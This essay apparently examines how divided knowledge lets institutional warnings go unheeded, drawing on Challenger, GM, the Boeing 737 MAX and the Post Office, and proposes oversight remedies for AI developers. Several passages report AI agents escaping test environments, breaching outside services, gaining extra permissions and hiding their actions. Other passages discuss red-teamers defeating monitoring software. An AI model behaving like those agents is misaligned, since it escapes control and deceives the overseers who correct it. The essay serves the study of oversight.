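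The results do not show how often this happens at work. Stasser and Titus's groups were students with nothing at stake, discussing a question with no demonstrably right answer. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, asked groups to identify a suspect from clues. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had all the clues, but groups that included people who knew one another did best when the clues were divided. Colleagues may therefore pool information better than the groups in the usual experiments. But the students were already sitting together, whereas Bongardt had to find out which agency held the file.

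A hidden profile is also an unusually bad way to divide information, because the researchers choose the facts so that each person's share is misleading. Stasser and Titus point out that when everyone has a small but representative sample, members can choose correctly without exchanging information. GM's engineers had a misleading share, because the unchanged part number seemed to rule out the switch as the cause.

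### Dividing knowledge without disaster

Air traffic controllers also divide their work, yet the aircraft they direct rarely collide. Each controller is responsible for one piece of airspace, and aircraft continually pass from one controller to another, often in a different building. Vaughan (2024) spent long periods at four control facilities in New England, sitting beside controllers and listening in as they worked. *System Effects, Failure, and Repair* compares air traffic control with NASA's shuttle programme. Both were short of money and worked to tight schedules, but only NASA had repeated catastrophes.

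In her account, controllers argue a lot. One who cannot take another aircraft replies "unable", and the sender has to keep it, which crowds the sender's own airspace and can delay aircraft further back. The two then have to negotiate. Neither can assume that somebody else has dealt with the aircraft, whereas the dozens of CIA officers who read the cables about al-Mihdhar and al-Hazmi could assume that somebody else had dealt with the matter. Controllers also have the same basic training and do the same kind of job, so they usually understand each other's warnings.

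In 2004, controllers from Boston and Manchester, New Hampshire, who had worked elbow to elbow in small, dark rooms, moved into a large shared control room. The move showed how much they had relied on hearing one another, which the old rooms had allowed without any special procedure. The new desks were further apart, which made this harder, and supervisors could not reach their staff quickly. A group of managers, union representatives and controllers redesigned the room, splitting its central ring of desks into two smaller rings with more gaps to walk through. New equipment, a staff shortage and resentment over pay also caused trouble at the time, so the episode does not isolate the effect of distance.

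Researchers have found similar habits elsewhere. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying what they called *high-reliability organisations*, which run dangerous technology with few serious accidents. They found that on American aircraft carriers several groups followed each landing over overlapping communication channels, and even a junior sailor who saw a danger on the deck could halt flight operations.

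These examples show that dividing knowledge does not by itself produce disaster. But researchers chose these organisations for their good records, much as inquiries choose institutions for their failures, so this comparison also suffers from selection bias. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined the American nuclear forces, which also had a good record. He found a series of alarming near misses and argued that the people involved had reasons to play them down.

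Air traffic control also has advantages that NASA lacked. Aircraft are standardised, whereas the shuttle was experimental. A controller who misunderstands a colleague will often see the effect on screen within minutes, but the 2010 warnings about Horizon had no such visible effect.

### Pressure, complexity and misconduct

Production pressure explains the shuttle accidents better than a lack of information does. According to Vaughan, Congress approved the shuttle programme because NASA promised it would more or less pay for itself, and the budget assumed a launch rate that NASA never achieved. On this view, telling managers more would have changed little, because pressure determined how much evidence of danger they demanded.

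The pressure also divided information among Thiokol's own engineers on the night before *Challenger*'s launch. They wanted a decision before 12.30 a.m., when crews at Kennedy would start loading fuel and a cancellation would become costly. To save time they split up the charts, and some engineers wrote the final recommendation without having seen the data. They faxed the charts without going through the whole set together. Some of the charts contradicted the 53°F limit they were proposing, and Marshall's managers seized on the contradictions.

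Divided information also mattered later that night. Vaughan writes that while Thiokol was off the line for half an hour, many people at the other two sites supported the engineers and were preparing to cancel the launch. The engineers did not know this, and the people at the other sites did not know that the engineers still objected after their managers had overruled them. Pressure therefore better explains why Marshall's managers discounted the warning, while divided information better explains why nobody spoke up at the end. Air traffic controllers also work under pressure, so pressure alone cannot be enough to cause such failures.

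The sociologist Charles Perrow offered a more pessimistic explanation in *Normal Accidents* (1984). In some technologies, the parts can interact in ways that nobody foresaw and operators cannot see, which he called *interactive complexity*. If the parts are also *tightly coupled*, one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in such systems. If he is right about a particular case, nobody had a missing piece of information to pass on, and an added safeguard might only create another unexpected interaction.

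Perrow's theory best fits the Hugging Face intrusion, in which OpenAI's agents interacted with one another and with an ordinary software service in ways nobody had planned. But staff had seen warning signs for six weeks, so complexity better explains how the agents got out than why OpenAI restarted the tests. The theory fits GM and the Post Office poorly, because both had years to intervene. Hixon was tightly coupled but not complex, since simple arithmetic would have revealed the danger.

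Misconduct is the simplest explanation. People who knew the truth may claim ignorance because it is their best defence, and they may have divided the information themselves to protect that defence. Misconduct best explains why the Post Office did not tell convicted subpostmasters what Simon Clarke had written about its expert witness. It also explains much of GM's delay after the spring of 2012, when, by its own admission, the company was concealing a defect it understood. It is a much less convincing explanation of GM's earlier confusion, which the federal regulator shared. Where there was misconduct, the division of information made it more effective, because defendants had no other way to learn about Horizon's bugs.

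Divided information is the best explanation where a single message would probably have changed what a particular person did. The captain of the *Herald* would almost certainly have waited if someone had told him that the bow doors were open. Bongardt was already asking about al-Mihdhar, though finding him might not have stopped the attacks. The engineers at Oak Ridge redesigned their plant after Feynman explained the danger. Oak Ridge is the closest of these cases to an experiment, because the same people ran the same plant before and after they learned the missing fact.

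### The arithmetic of handovers

Even reliable people will often fail to assemble a complete warning if it has many parts. Suppose, for illustration, that five pieces of information must each be handed over once to reach the person who can act, and that each has a 90% chance of arriving. If the handovers are independent, the chance that all five arrive is 0.9⁵, or 59%. With ten pieces, it falls to 35%.

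A second, independent route that carries the same five fragments also fails to deliver the full set 41% of the time. Both routes fail about 17% of the time (0.41 × 0.41), so at least one delivers everything 83% of the time. If the recipient can also combine fragments from the two routes, each fragment has a 99% chance of arriving and the full set has a 95% chance.

In practice, routes are seldom independent, because they tend to start from the same person or assumption. NASA held a series of reviews, and about 150 people took part in the one that Marshall's director chaired. Vaughan found that engineers fixed any problem one board raised before they went to the next board, so each board received the work group's original judgement with more data in support. GM's investigators kept relying on Ray DeGiorgio's word that the switch had not changed. Bongardt's appeal to the FBI's lawyers went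 through the analyst who had already turned him down.

The effect on the calculation is large. Suppose each route still delivers the full set 59% of the time, but in 30% of cases a shared cause, such as a wrong assumption, blocks both. A second route then raises the chance of success from 59% to only 68%.

The person who receives all five fragments must also recognise what they mean. If recipients do so half the time, the chance that someone receives and understands the warning is 30% with one route and 42% with two independent routes. With one route and a recipient who recognises the danger nine times out of ten, the chance would be 53%.

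## Designing oversight for institutions that divide knowledge

Regulators divide knowledge too. When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, some of its staff knew that Boeing had made a piece of flight-control software much more powerful, but the engineers who most needed to know did not. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Both times, the software kept pushing the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

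### How the FAA lost track of MCAS

The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing first designed it for rare high-speed manoeuvres and let it move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

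The change mattered because Boeing was counting on pilots to correct a false activation within about four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, according to *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the Joint Authorities Technical Review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. At that rate, it would reach the old limit and stop in about two seconds, whatever the pilot did, but it could run for nine seconds under the new limit.

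The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) shows how quickly the FAA's information went out of date. On the morning of 30 March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a redesign of MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software. At 11.16 a.m. that day Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, e-mailed the FAA group that evaluated pilot training and asked for approval to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether Forkner did.

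The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020) reports the Transportation Department inspector general's conclusion that the FAA's flight-test staff knew MCAS had become more powerful, but key certification engineers and the people deciding on pilot training did not. Boeing maintains that it told regulators about the change many times and that FAA staff watched the expanded system in flight tests. Both accounts can be true, because telling one part of the FAA did not inform the others.

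Documents about MCAS were also split between two certification plans, one for the stabiliser and one for the autopilot, and Boeing did not update the plans to describe the system's new low-speed role. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. A month later the agency also handed over approval of the stabiliser's safety analysis, which it had originally kept for itself.

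The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that information about MCAS had gone to "disconnected groups". Its members believed that if the FAA's technical staff had known the details, they would probably have demanded an "issue paper", a formal examination of an unusual design. The paper would probably have exposed the danger that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, which the pilot controls. None of the certification's 88 issue papers was specifically about MCAS.

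Some of this division was deliberate. In 2013 a group of Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to the existing "speed trim" system. According to the notes of their meeting, calling it a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". The House report, written by the committee's Democratic staff, is harsher on Boeing than the technical review, but the meeting notes came from Boeing itself.

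The panel had the benefit of hindsight when it judged what the FAA would have done. The flight-test staff knew that MCAS had changed, and there is no sign that they thought it dangerous. A better system would have passed on news of the change even if nobody was worried about it.

### Deciding in advance what to escalate

GM's engineers and OpenAI's on-call staff each had to decide whether a warning was serious enough to pass on, and both decided it was not. One remedy is to list events that staff must always report. US airlines, for example, must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of any flight-control failure or in-flight fire, even if the aircraft lands safely. A similar rule could have required Boeing to reopen the safety analysis whenever it gave software more power over a control surface, and to tell every FAA office that had relied on the earlier version.

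Some hospitals train nurses to call an emergency team whenever a patient's pulse, breathing or blood pressure crosses a set limit. Ken Hillman and colleagues tested this approach in the MERIT trial, published in 2005, which randomly assigned 12 of 23 Australian hospitals to introduce such teams. Those hospitals made far more emergency calls, but did not have significantly fewer cardiac arrests, unplanned transfers to intensive care or unexpected deaths. Staff often failed to call even when a patient met the criteria. Later reviews that pooled more studies were more favourable, though many of those studies only compared hospitals before and after the change. A rule about when to raise an alarm can increase reporting, but people still have to follow it, and somebody has to respond well.

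The rule can also produce too many alerts, especially when software does the reporting. Suppose an AI developer runs a million agents a month and 100 of them do something dangerous. A monitor catches 95 of the 100 but also flags 1% of the harmless agents. Staff then get about 10,000 alerts, and fewer than one in 100 are real. If the monitor flagged only 0.01% of the harmless agents, there would be about 195 alerts, and almost half would be real.

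This is a reason to choose triggers that are matters of fact. It is usually easy to establish whether an agent in a closed test has reached the internet, while "suspicious reasoning" could describe many harmless runs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth. In May 2026, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents at major developers acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments, agents gaining extra permissions and attempts to hide what an agent had done. Any of these could serve as a trigger, and OpenAI has since written some triggers of its own.

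### Naming someone for each risk

A person with a warning also needs to know whom to tell. Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards complained in 2013 that top bankers had escaped blame for failures by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". Under the senior managers regime, which began in 2016, each senior manager at a British bank has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can penalise that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

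A test of reasonable steps makes ignorance a weaker excuse, because those steps can include finding out. In 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system and locked many of them out of their accounts. In 2023 regulators fined the bank's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not checked carefully enough that the supplier was ready. The Post Office's executives relied on Fujitsu in a similar way, but no comparable rules applied to them.

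The evidence for the regime's wider effect is weaker. In a 2020 evaluation by the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individuals' behaviour. But these firms were answering their own regulator, and the survey could not show whether they would avoid the next failure. Regulators have also penalised very few senior managers.

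Making someone responsible for a risk does not guarantee that they understand it. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, was an obvious person to hold responsible for its design, yet the House committee concluded that he had approved MCAS without fully understanding it. When the committee's staff asked him whose job it was to tell the FAA about a change to MCAS, he answered that "the certification plans would have to be updated". But if OpenAI had made a named person responsible for escapes from test environments, the team that saw one in May 2026 would at least have had someone to tell.

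### A technical authority outside the project

After *Columbia*, NASA created the independent technical authority that the accident board had recommended, which reported to the agency's chief engineer through its own chain of command. NASA also set up a separate engineering and safety centre that could run its own tests. An engineer who disagreed with a project manager could appeal to someone outside the project.

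The first serious test came in 2006, before the second shuttle flight after *Columbia*. NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, voted against launching because foam might still break away from parts of the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter in the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Scolese and O'Connor recorded their objections but did not appeal, and the shuttle returned safely.

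The safe return does not prove that Griffin was right, since shuttles had also survived many flights with damaged O-rings. But the authority served its purpose by ensuring he knew that his most senior engineer and his head of safety objected, and why, although it could not make him heed their warning. By contrast, the officials who launched *Challenger* had heard nothing of Thiokol's objections.

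Overseers can also be independent in name only. Boeing employees did much of the MAX's certification on the FAA's behalf, and one of them approved the 2013 plan to play down MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review heard reports of undue pressure on these employees. It recommended that they be able to talk to FAA engineers without fear of punishment, and that manufacturers have a safety group independent of their designers. Sixteen months later, the inspector general made 14 recommendations after finding that the arrangement still did not ensure the employees' independence, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021).

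Independent overseers need enough expertise to make their own judgements. The technical review found that the FAA office overseeing Boeing was short of specialists, and that some of its engineers knew little about important parts of the MAX. Delegation gave the FAA access to Boeing's expertise but left the agency less able to check what Boeing told it.

### Confidential reports and whistleblowers

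In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had told TWA's pilots.

The FAA responded by setting up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. NASA runs it so that pilots do not have to report their mistakes to the agency that can punish them. Staff remove names and other identifying details, look for patterns and send out alerts. A pilot who reports an accidental rule violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The system has received more than two million reports, which is good evidence that people trust it. It is much harder to say how many crashes it has prevented, because reporting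 is voluntary and many other things made flying safer over the same period.

Confidential safety reports can enter a database without reaching anyone who will ground an aircraft. In November 2018, after the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, an American captain filed a report calling the aircraft's flight manual "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". Other pilots also described problems, but the reports did not prevent the second crash.

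Whistleblowing is for cases where the normal channels have failed or the people running them are the problem. In a 2010 paper, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees had exposed 17% of them. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their jobs significantly changed. In health care, where the law can give whistleblowers a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the cases, compared with 14% in other industries. Legal protection may therefore work better when combined with a reward.

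Whistleblowers also tend to come forward late. The Senate Commerce Committee began hearing from aviation whistleblowers in April 2019, weeks after the second MAX crash. Their information led to a 20-month inquiry, which reported that Boeing had improperly influenced simulator tests of how pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The tests were part of recertifying the aircraft, so the disclosure could still help future passengers.

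Employers may also try to identify an anonymous source. In 2018 British regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to find out who had written an anonymous letter about a colleague. He was one of the first people penalised under the senior managers regime, and he kept his job.

### Planting a warning

A company can test its escalation rules before it needs them. Airports already test baggage screeners in a similar way. Software inserts the image of a gun or bomb into an X-ray of an ordinary bag and records whether the screener notices. To test escalation, a company could give a junior engineer a realistic report of a dangerous fault and time how long it takes to reach someone who can stop the work. It should also compare what that person hears with the original report. At NASA, warnings about the O-rings reached top management in 1985 but lost most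 of their detail on the way.

There is little evidence that such drills prevent disasters. In the closest exercise at an AI company, an employee of METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's monitoring software and reported in October 2026 that they had found several new weaknesses. METR had done similar work at Anthropic in March. Neither exercise was designed to test whether a person who received an alert would tell the right manager.

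A few successful drills would not prove much. If a company plants ten warnings and all ten arrive, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). Staff can also learn to recognise drills, and those who suspect that a real alarm is an exercise may respond slowly. Drills are most useful when they fail, because the company can then see where the warning stopped.

### What the law requires of AI developers

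Three sets of rules now require AI developers to report some incidents to a government:

| Law | Deadline for reporting | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident"; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
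| EU AI Act and its code of practice | "Without undue delay"; under the code, from 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms | Duties since August 2025; the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026 |

SB 53 would probably not have made OpenAI report the Medicare portal breach. Most of its incident categories involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The EU's AI Act excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the models that led both of OpenAI's intrusions were experimental and never meant for release. These definitions leave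 out some of the early, less harmful incidents that are most useful as warnings.

The start of the reporting period also matters. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 counted 72 hours from when a developer had enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law that December, after negotiating changes, her office described the deadline as 72 hours from determining that an incident had occurred. The second wording could let a company finish its own inquiry before the 72 hours begin.

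SB 53 is stronger on internal reporting. Large developers must give certain employees an anonymous way to report dangers, give monthly updates to the person who made the report, and brief officers and directors at least every quarter. Monthly updates would make it harder for managers to acknowledge a warning and then forget it, as GM's managers did. The law also prohibits retaliation, but only against employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who noticed a problem while maintaining a package server might not be protected. In the EU, people who report breaches of the AI Act have had whistleblower protection since August 2026.

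### Evaluators inside the companies

Reporting laws work only if a company recognises that it has something to report. An outsider with good access might notice the problem first. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face intrusion, because it happened during development. The risk also depended on OpenAI's procedures, such as which tests it monitored. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it does external evaluations, but the facts of the intrusion support it.

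METR's proposal would give incident investigators more access than OpenAI allowed in the summer. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They might also retrain a model without some of its data to find out what caused the behaviour. METR says this could take weeks or months, so it suggests narrower early reports to give the public the basic facts.

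In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work with access similar to an employee's. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the six researchers have company laptops and office space, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR can publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

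These terms would let METR study how people pass warnings to one another, which OpenAI excluded from the investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion. METR's published work on Anthropic has so far been narrower. By early November, METR had reviewed two sections of the company's August risk report, on misalignment and automated research.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, does narrow reviews and needs permission to publish. Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, also has a joint business group with Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, published by Tom's Guide, notes that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work, and that a group of evaluators had written an open letter opposing significant commercial ties of this kind. GM raised the same doubt about independence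 when it chose its own outside counsel to investigate the ignition switch.

OpenAI signed its agreements with four assessors in November. Mowshowitz points out that the company presented them as fulfilling an accord AI companies had signed at the White House, and did not mention Altman's stronger promise of employee-level access. Mowshowitz hopes the agreements are a step towards keeping that promise. No law requires these arrangements, so both companies can still end them.

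The six people on the METR team may also have access to more material than they can read. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell predicts that the team will spend most of its time keeping up. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners that regulators station in big banks, but Krell replies that banks get much larger teams.

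Experience in the nuclear industry suggests that more reading time would not be enough. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors with wide access at every nuclear power plant. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the reactor's steel lid. According to a 2004 report by the Government Accountability Office, the commission's inspectors had known of signs of leaks and corrosion but had not recognised their importance or fully passed them on.

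### Secrecy and safety

AI companies have good reasons to restrict information. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, can run a copy without the company's safeguards. Rivals would also like to know how the company trained the model. Each additional person with access increases the risk of a leak. If each person independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak among *n* people that year is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 5% for 50 people and about 63% for 1,000.

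By the same formula, adding six overseers to the 50 people raises the risk of a leak only from 4.9% to 5.4%. If a leak and an accident would do equal harm, the overseers are worth having as long as they reduce the yearly chance of an accident by more than about 0.6 percentage points. If a leak would be ten times worse, they would have to reduce the chance of an accident by almost six points.

Letting a few overseers see everything is probably riskier than their small number suggests. If a company divides its secrets into ten compartments, a leak by an ordinary employee exposes one, but a leak by an overseer could expose all ten. By that measure, six overseers pose as much risk as 60 ordinary employees, and they are much more attractive targets for spies. Evaluators have to protect themselves too. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models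 and later probed its systems, though it believes they got nothing sensitive.

Overseers don't need every secret. To see that agents were escaping from tests, someone at OpenAI would have needed incident reports and monitoring records, but not a copy of the model's weights. Feynman's disclosure at Oak Ridge was limited in the same way. A company could let its safety staff see every incident while keeping the weights on machines they cannot copy from.

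The two kinds of information are harder to separate when a danger comes from training. The training records that would have shown how OpenAI was rewarding its agents for getting round obstacles may also reveal valuable research methods. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes this overlap as a source of disputes and redactions. Its unnamed sources said that until early October 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

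The companies also discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators, and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Both measures would reduce leaks, but an engineer may be less frank with an evaluator while a colleague is listening. The ban would also make it harder to notice that two companies had the same problem. United's pilots knew about the mountain near Washington but TWA's did not, because nobody was collecting reports from both airlines. METR could compare incidents across the industry in May 2026 only because four competing companies had given it information.

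### Written records and box-ticking

Most of these remedies create documents that lawyers can use against the people who write them. Somebody at the Post Office reportedly wanted no minutes of its calls about Horizon for this reason. American aviation law bars the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about an accident from lawsuits for damages, but allows the facts it gathers to be used. SB 53 exempts developers' incident reports from California's public records law. Such protection encourages candour, but it can also hide evidence from people who have been harmed. Subpostmasters needed the records that the Post Office had most reason not to keep. Confidentiality should therefore cover who raised a concern and what investigators thought of it, but not whether a system was faulty.

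People can also complete every form without thinking about the danger. American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* reports that the FAA carried out its first detailed review of MCAS in January 2019, after the first crash and before the second. The House committee's staff read the draft review, which identified gaps in what Boeing had told the FAA about MCAS but found that Boeing had complied with the rules.
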